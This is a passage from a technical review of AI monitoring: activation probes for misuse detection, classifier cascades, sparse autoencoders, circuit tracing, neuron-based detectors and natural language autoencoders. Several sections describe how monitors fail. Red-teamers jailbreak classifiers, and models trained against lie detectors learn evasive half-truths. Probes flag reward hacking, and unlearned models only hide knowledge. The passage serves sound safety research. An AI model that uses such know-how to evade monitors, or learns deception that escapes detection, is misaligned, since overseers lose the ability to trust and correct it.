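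The two averaging designs looked acceptable on short prompts but missed nearly all the long attacks, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. The maximum caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, which makes it unusable for a service that handles code. Only the rolling windows did well on both without being trained on long prompts.

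Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. A team would incur this cost each time it retrained its probes after a model update. The best design lowered the weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 seeds lowered it by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. An automated search found another design with about the same error as the selected one.

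The probe compares less favourably with Flash than some of the paper's wording suggests. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but their results table gives that variant a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash. The selected probe's error was 2.64%. It missed fewer long attacks than Flash, but the counts are small enough to leave that lead uncertain. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe missed seven and Flash 14. The probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. Still, it came close to Flash's overall accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

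These findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs on the public versions of Gemini, but the error rates in the table come from test sets, not from live traffic.

### How many alarms are real

Take again the service with 100 attacks in a million requests. With a false positive rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of about 9%, the selected probe catches 91 attacks and flags about 7,000 harmless requests. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $a$ the false positive rate and $m$ the miss rate,

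$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)\,a} = \frac{0.0001\times 0.91}{0.0001\times 0.91+0.9999\times 0.007}\approx\frac{1}{78}$$

Only one alarm in 78 is real. Catching more attacks would barely raise that share, since even a probe that missed none would have one real alarm in 71. Reducing false positives raises it much more. With the stricter threshold described above (0.21% false positives, 16.7% missed), one alarm in 26 is real, although the probe misses 17 attacks instead of nine.

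The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are, which a developer can only estimate. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, one alarm in nine would be real. This share can therefore change from week to week without any change to the probe.

### Adding a second stage

A cascade sends the probe's alarms to a slower, more accurate detector. In the example, the second detector would read only 7,091 of the million requests, or 0.7%. Suppose the second detector is Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a false positive rate of 0.3% and a miss rate of 8.6%. How much adding it helps depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes.

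| Set-up | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 91 | 7,000 | 1 in 78 |
| Probe, then Flash; errors independent | 84 | 21 | 4 in 5 |
| Probe, then Flash; Flash wrong about 14% of the harmless requests it receives | 84 | 986 | 1 in 13 |
| Probe, then Flash; errors overlap completely | 91 | 3,000 | 1 in 34 |

The second row multiplies the error rates of the two stages, which is valid only if the probe and Flash make errors independently, both on harmless requests and on attacks. This is doubtful for harmless requests, because the ones that reach Flash will include many legitimate security questions. Kramár and colleagues found that Flash flagged 14% of such questions when they were short, which is the figure in the third row. Even that might be too low, since Flash would receive only the questions that the probe had already wrongly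 flagged. A developer can measure the rate directly by labelling a sample of harmless requests that the probe has flagged.

Reviewing only the probe's alarms cannot catch attacks that the probe missed. Developers can reduce the number of missed attacks by lowering the probe's threshold. This causes more false alarms, but each one uses only a little computation and does not block a user.

Kramár and colleagues instead built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Flash decides the cases in between. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. At the best setting, the share of cases sent to Flash was 8% according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix. Either share would make the cascade far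 cheaper than running Flash on everything. One weakness is that Flash does not recheck harmless prompts that the probe scores above the upper threshold.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined probes with more compute-intensive detectors on Llama-3.3-70B to find high-stakes interactions, in which the conversation suggests that serious harm could result. This category is much broader than a single kind of misuse, which suits a first stage that selects conversations for closer review. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the longer chain that OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own agents. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

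### The classifiers that guard Claude

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a full system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer and scores each token of a conversation, including Claude's reply as it appears.

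Training such a probe raises a problem that the Gemini study avoided by judging only whole prompts. The labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is finished. Imagine two replies with the same harmless opening, one of which later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because the label is "harmful" half the time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a different weight in the training loss:

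$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/T}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The harmless opening gets almost no weight because its score is low, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring it as harmless. In an exchange with no harm, the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight, so training concentrates on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm. Both the averaging and the weighting improved the probe, and using every layer worked better than using fewer.

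When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

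Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% for an earlier published system. Their table also has closer comparisons, with mixed results. Their own version of the earlier system flagged 0.073%, but a cascade of two text classifiers flagged only 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. The new system needed about an eighth as much computation as the cascade without probes and about a fortieth as much as a single large classifier.

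The system raised at most 500 false alarms per million exchanges, since that was its total flag rate. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct. The flag rate doesn't show how many attacks the system missed, because the total number of attacks is unknown.

To estimate those, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier system. This is weak evidence of a difference, because at the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

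Cunningham and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the stages make the same mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A probe and a text classifier are therefore a better pair than two text classifiers, at least for catching attacks. The test did not cover harmless requests, so it does not show whether the pair is also better at avoiding false alarms.

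### Watching agents at work

An agent may work for hours on a task in which only one step is harmful. A monitor that finds that step is more useful than one that flags the whole session, because it allows the system to intervene at the right time. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe designed for this purpose on Reflection AI's model Beam-501B-A23B. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so each score can reflect earlier messages.

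A language model divided sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. The training set had over a million chunks. In one comparison, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the same probe trained on one label per session scored 0.641. The session-label probe was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm somewhere.

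With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text chunk by chunk, detected 72.7%. Part of the probe's lead comes from flagging more chunks overall, since it also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, against 7.2% for Kimi K3. The two detected similar shares of harmful sessions, 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3, so the probe's advantage is in finding where the harm occurs. But the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful chunk in 28% of harmful sessions, and another 6% had no alarm.

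The same thresholds gave different false positive rates on different data. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, 2.5% of harmless sessions from the researchers' own simulations, and 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data. It also flagged 19.3% of harmless sessions supplied by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, though this figure has a large margin of error. A base-rate calculation using the 0.56% figure could underestimate the false alarms on deployment data by a factor of 12. This is a strong reason to set thresholds on a sample of the traffic the monitor will handle.

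Alfano and colleagues also measured how the probe affected speed. When the probe shared the model's four GPUs, throughput with 64 users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but the service then used five GPUs instead of four, so throughput per GPU fell by about 20%. Holding back each token until its score arrives slows the service, even though the probe itself needs almost no computation.

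Finally, they replayed successful attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had made on Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted flagged attacks as blocked. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Determined attackers have defeated every detector that researchers have tested.

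### Using the detector's score in training

Developers may be tempted to use a good detector in training as well. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to earn a reward. A developer could subtract the probe's score from the reward so that the model learns not to cheat. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using their own probe as a training signal, but they consider it an open question whether the probe would remain robust if used this way.

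In reinforcement learning, the developer would train the model to maximise something like

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \lambda D(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $R(y)$ is the ordinary reward for an answer $y$, $D(y)$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The last term, known as KL regularisation, penalises the model $\pi$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

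A model trained to lower a lie detector's score, $D(y)$, can do so by becoming honest or by finding lies that the detector misses. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1 point, an honest answer earns 0.6, and a detected lie earns nothing. If the detector catches 95% of typical lies, they earn 0.05 on average, less than honest answers. But if it catches only 20% of carefully worded half-truths, those earn 0.8 on average, and training will favour them over honesty. The detector's accuracy on the hardest lies the model can discover therefore matters much more than its average accuracy.

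The research organisation FAR.AI observed this kind of evasion in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). In the published examples, its detector gave lies probabilities above 0.999 even when they were written in casual language, a foreign language or verse. But after reinforcement learning with the detector, one model produced technically false answers that used evasive wording or partial truths, and these got much lower scores.

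Training led to honesty more reliably when the detector was accurate and the regularisation towards an honest reference model was strong. An accurate detector leaves fewer lies that would increase the reward, and a large $\beta$ heavily penalises moving far enough from the reference model to find them. Strong regularisation helps only if the reference model is honest, since it would otherwise help to preserve that model's dishonesty.

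These conditions are hard to verify on a commercial model because nobody has a full list of its lies. If alarms become rarer during training, the model may be lying less, or it may have learned to evade the detector. Its activations may also have shifted so that the probe no longer fits them, as happened to many of Duan's probes after fine-tuning. To distinguish these explanations, a developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as human labels on a sample of answers or a second detector.

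## Feature dictionaries and circuit graphs on large models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and attribution graphs, unlike probes, can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Their value depends on their coverage, or how much of the model's computation they capture. If an auditor finds no feature for deception in an SAE with low coverage, the model may still represent deception in computation that the SAE does not capture.

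### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the few active features' directions plus a constant. In the original recipe, training minimises

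$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary for GPT-4o with 512,000 features and $k = 64$ (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*).

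Reconstruction error is the part of $x$ that $\hat{x}$ fails to reproduce. Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained feature dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, with fewer than 300 features active per token.

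A missing feature is a concept that the model uses but the dictionary does not contain. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had about 33.5 million entries. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing because they have little effect on the dictionary's training loss.

Dead features are dictionary entries that never activate. About 65% of the features in that largest dictionary were dead, which left some 12 million working features. In a dictionary an eighth of the size, 35% were dead, which left 2.7 million. Making the dictionary eight times larger therefore gave only about 4.3 times as many working features.

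Tillman and Mossing counted a feature as dead once it had gone 10 million tokens without activating. To revive such features, they used a second loss term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert (x-\hat{x}) - \hat{e}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the leftover error using 512 dead features. The term trains dead features to capture what the working ones miss.

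### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A stricter test of coverage replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on its 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary, broadly agreed. Tracing features through several layers would require inserting several SAEs, which could degrade the model's predictions further.

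Bushnaq's complaint was that papers reported the loss on a scale that hid the size of the problem. Suppose a model's loss falls with training compute $C$ towards a floor $E$ that no amount of compute can get below. If $L$ is the model's normal loss and $L'$ is its loss with the SAE inserted, then

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_{\text{effective}}}{C} = \left(\frac{L-E}{L'-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

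With the plausible but invented values $L = 2.0$, $E = 1.7$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, a 6% rise in loss, to 2.12, is equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute, and a 15% rise, to 2.30, to losing 99%.

One later improvement was to replace SAEs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model built so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors, which the learned vectors can be checked against. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and the closest learned ones was 52.6% higher. The advantage may be smaller on ordinary models, which are less tidy.

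### From a dictionary to an attribution graph

A list of features does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers also need to know how much each feature contributes to later ones, which is hard to calculate through an MLP because its output is not a simple sum of separate effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) solves this with a replacement model that substitutes transcoders for the MLPs. The Dallas question, written as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", illustrates the procedure.

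1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save how strongly each attention head draws on each token, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors.
2. Replace every MLP with transcoder features. At each layer and token, add an error node, a fixed vector equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoders' prediction. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output, "Austin".
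3. Hold the attention and the rescaling factors at their saved values. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the tokens of the prompt.
4. Calculate every contribution. A feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ and output direction $d_s$ contributes the following to a feature $t$ with input direction $e_t$, where the matrix $M$ describes the fixed route between them:

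$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} M\, e_t$$

5. Work backwards from "Austin" and delete everything with little influence on it. Put the remaining features into groups with similar roles, such as several features for Texas.
6. Test the graph on the original model. Suppress the Texas group, add features for California, and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento".

When Anthropic's researchers made this change in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer did change to "Sacramento". The open-source package *circuit-tracer* lets anyone with suitable transcoders calculate such graphs, edit them in a browser and run the interventions.

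Error nodes represent the part of the model's computation that the features don't capture. Suppose the Texas feature receives an input of 4.0, made up of 2.4 from "Dallas", 1.0 from "state" and 0.6 from error nodes. Then 15% of its input is unexplained. If every step in a chain of reasoning lost 15%, a two-step chain would be 72% explained and a five-step chain only 44%. The replacement score for a whole graph is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features instead of error nodes. Even a small error node can matter, because it might carry, for example, a memorised link between Dallas and Austin that doesn't involve Texas.

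In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that understanding a circuit took a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, graphs for 500 similar prompts would take 1,500 hours and give satisfying insight into about 125 of them.

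Later work addresses parts of this problem. In May 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators made the method available for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The original method also treated attention as fixed, so a graph could show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to "Dallas". In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention through interactions between features and add the results to the graphs. That month it also published a toy model of how a transcoder can fail by producing the same output as the MLP through a different mechanism. Error nodes cannot reveal this failure because the outputs match.

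A feature's label is a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat this as a preliminary result, like one shared at a lab meeting.

### Do dictionary features beat ordinary probes?

A dictionary with gaps could still be useful if SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on feature strengths $z$, detected concepts better than classifiers trained on the raw activation $x$. The encoder discards information, so an SAE probe may be unable to detect a concept whose feature is missing. But if the dictionary has a feature for the concept, the probe needs fewer labelled examples to find it.

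Dictionaries did not outperform simpler methods in most early comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including versions with few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They found no consistent benefit over ordinary methods such as logistic regression. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE probes were worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests of kinds not seen in training. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

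Tillman and Mossing got better results on GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. With enough labelled examples, SAE probes beat a linear probe on the last token's activation in most of these tasks. For harassment, a classifier using just ten features was competitive. But when the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes did worse than the linear probe in two of four comparisons. The problem was clearest when probes were trained on English and tested on other languages.

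The probes also differed in how much of the text they read. The SAE probe used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the linear probe read only the last token. Max-pooling suits features because they are normally zero, so a high value suggests that the concept appeared somewhere. Individual numbers in a raw activation have no such fixed meaning, and max-pooling made the raw probes worse. In the film reviews, where the last token probably holds most of the relevant information, max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes when examples were scarce. Some of the dictionary's advantage on the other tasks may therefore come from reading the whole text.

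The most favourable result comes from a product. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector the two companies built to do this. They could not train on customers' private data, so they used synthetic messages in English and Japanese. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main model. An SAE with 32,768 features converts the small model's activations into feature strengths, and a classifier then labels every token.

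On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did, and they lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real data. They also beat attention probes, which read the whole text, so pooling is less likely to explain this advantage. Prompting the same Llama model to find the information gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. Language models that matched the probe's accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

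| Study | What the probes classified | SAE probes against probes on raw activations | After a change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Whole texts, 113 tasks | No consistent benefit | Worse |
| Google DeepMind | Whole requests | No clear benefit | Worse |
| Tillman and Mossing | Whole passages, 4 tasks | Usually better with enough examples | Worse in 2 of 4 comparisons |
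| Goodfire and Rakuten | Each token | Better, except on English alone | Better |

The Rakuten task differed from the others in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. It required a decision on every token, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. Tillman and Mossing tested their probes on languages absent from the probes' training data, whereas Rakuten's training data included both languages and the shift was from synthetic to real messages. Goodfire also suspects that its fairly small dictionary helped. A larger one may split a concept such as "surname" into many narrow features, and a classifier trained on limited data may pick only those that appear in its examples.

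The choice of classifier may have mattered too. Goodfire tried several and kept the best for each kind of input. Both of those it kept were built from decision trees, which examine one number at a time and so suit features better than raw activations. A linear probe that scored slightly lower on synthetic messages might have lost less accuracy on real ones.

Neither of the favourable studies shows that SAE probes are the best detectors available. A fine-tuned text classifier, based on a much smaller model than Llama, matched Rakuten's SAE probe when detections had to have exactly the right boundaries and beat it when detecting half the item was enough. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a small fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. Any probe lets a company add new categories later without retraining the existing detectors, although Goodfire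 gives this as its argument for the SAE. The dictionary adds readable inputs, which can help a developer notice that a detector relies on an irrelevant pattern.

These results give little reason to train a dictionary just for detection, but a team that already has one can try both kinds of probe on a sample of its own traffic with little extra effort.

### Using the model's own neurons

Every MLP already contains something like a dictionary. In the gated MLPs that most current models use, neuron $i$ computes two numbers from its input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies $u_i$ by a function $\sigma$ of $g_i$. The MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector $w_i$:

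$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

If an analyst keeps all the neurons, the reconstruction error is zero and nothing needs training. Researchers had moved away from neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence and that most neurons are understandable.

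#### How much dictionaries add

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. They counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, these features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

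They also built a replacement model that keeps only the strongest neurons at each layer and passes the result through a trained linear correction. Its reconstruction error was substantially higher than the transcoders', but its token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct thus seems to have little effect on the output, so the variance a tool explains is a poor measure of how much computation it captures. The comparison favours neurons, though, because the correction was trained partly to match the original model's token probabilities, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct.

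Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate their results when they write that only neuron features recur when a transcoder is retrained from another seed. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in their smallest dictionary, which had 32,000 entries, but only 48% in their largest, which had a million.

Transcoders did clearly better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect one of 1,500 specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Yet the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 at telling texts with the phrase from texts without it. A neuron that responds to political leaders, for example, might separate texts containing "prime minister" from random ones without being specific to the phrase. High classification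 accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a tool contains the concept it is supposed to detect.

Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, where they matched 20.1% of the phrases. For attribution graphs, the better transcoders still had higher replacement scores than an equal number of neurons, although neuron graphs for Gemma 3 27B did contain understandable features related to distress.

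#### How many neurons a prediction needs

Neurons are useful for analysis only if a manageable number of them matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this test was easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

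The 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. When *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The 2.9% rise in loss is not trivial either, since with the invented values used above for SAEs, it would be equivalent to losing about 69% of the training compute.

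Inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts. An analyst could not read 286,000 neurons for every token. Transcoders with 64 active features in each of the largest model's 62 layers would use about 4,000 features per token, though they would leave more out. Attribution graphs reduce the number by keeping only the components that influence one answer, so neurons may be more practical for explaining single answers than for describing everything a model does.

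#### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

The most direct evidence on usefulness comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026. They used open-weight models without any training. To find a neuron for a concept, they used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, drawing on the passages that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions of the neuron, and the words its output vector promotes. They then used the neuron's activation as a detector and its output vector $w_i$ as a steering vector.

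These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer facing a new kind of misuse could therefore start with a neuron before any labelled examples exist, and replace it with a probe once there are enough. More surprisingly, the neurons steered the models about as well as methods that require training.

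Choosing neurons by their output as well as their input probably helps. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion post, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

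Using neurons also avoids the problem that a dictionary made before fine-tuning can lack features for what fine-tuning added. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons as its base version, so an auditor can compare the two neuron by neuron without retraining anything. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. They also examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who checked only the models' answers could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

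## Models that describe activations in words

Dictionaries and neurons represent an activation as a list of fixed items, which an analyst still has to interpret. An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes the activation in sentences. Anyone can read the sentences, and they can express relations between ideas that a list of labels leaves out. But like other language models, a verbaliser can write convincing sentences that are false.

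### Training a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbaliser, which describes an activation in words, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both from copies of the model under study.

1. The software takes an activation $h$ from one layer of the model, usually in the middle or somewhat later, and scales it to length 1.
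2. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At a reserved place in the prompt, where a token's vector would normally go, the software inserts the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ without seeing $h$ or the original text. A learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate, $\hat h$.

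Training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 $$

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the unexplained fraction used for dictionaries. FVE is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Unmodified copies of the model cannot do this task. The verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training, which they call a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and writes a summary of the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the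 summary. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The two copies then train together. The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards those that let the reconstructor predict the activation with less error. The reconstructor trains on the same batch, learning to predict the activations from these descriptions. This stage needs no summaries by Claude. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

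### What the loss leaves open

The loss compares one activation with another and never checks the description against the facts. Imagine a verbaliser that swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it writes, paired with a reconstructor that swaps them back before reading. The score would be the same as before, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion wherever either word appeared. The same holds for any reversible rewording $\pi$, where $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor:

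$$R'\big(V'(h)\big) = R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big) = R\big(V(h)\big)$$

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses this argument to prove that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

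Readability depends on the warm start and on a penalty for moving too far from the verbaliser's initial way of writing. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Even with both safeguards, writing quality declined steadily during training. The verbaliser could also improve its score by copying the text that produced the activation. It does quote some sentences, but it cannot copy many of the texts in full because its descriptions are shorter.

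*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* showed, using NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, that whether the descriptions are true also depends on the warm start. In one experiment, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. In another, Claude made the warm-start summaries as false as it could. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true.

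The normally trained NLA did better, but only 7.6% of its claims were true, down from 21% after the warm start. The last passage of a description usually quotes the final token correctly, even when the rest is invented, which may partly explain how an NLA can reach a high FVE with mostly false claims. An NLA trained to write only that passage reached an FVE of 0.67. These NLAs were small and trained on little data, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude's NLAs. But the experiment does show that a developer cannot use a high FVE as evidence that the descriptions are true.

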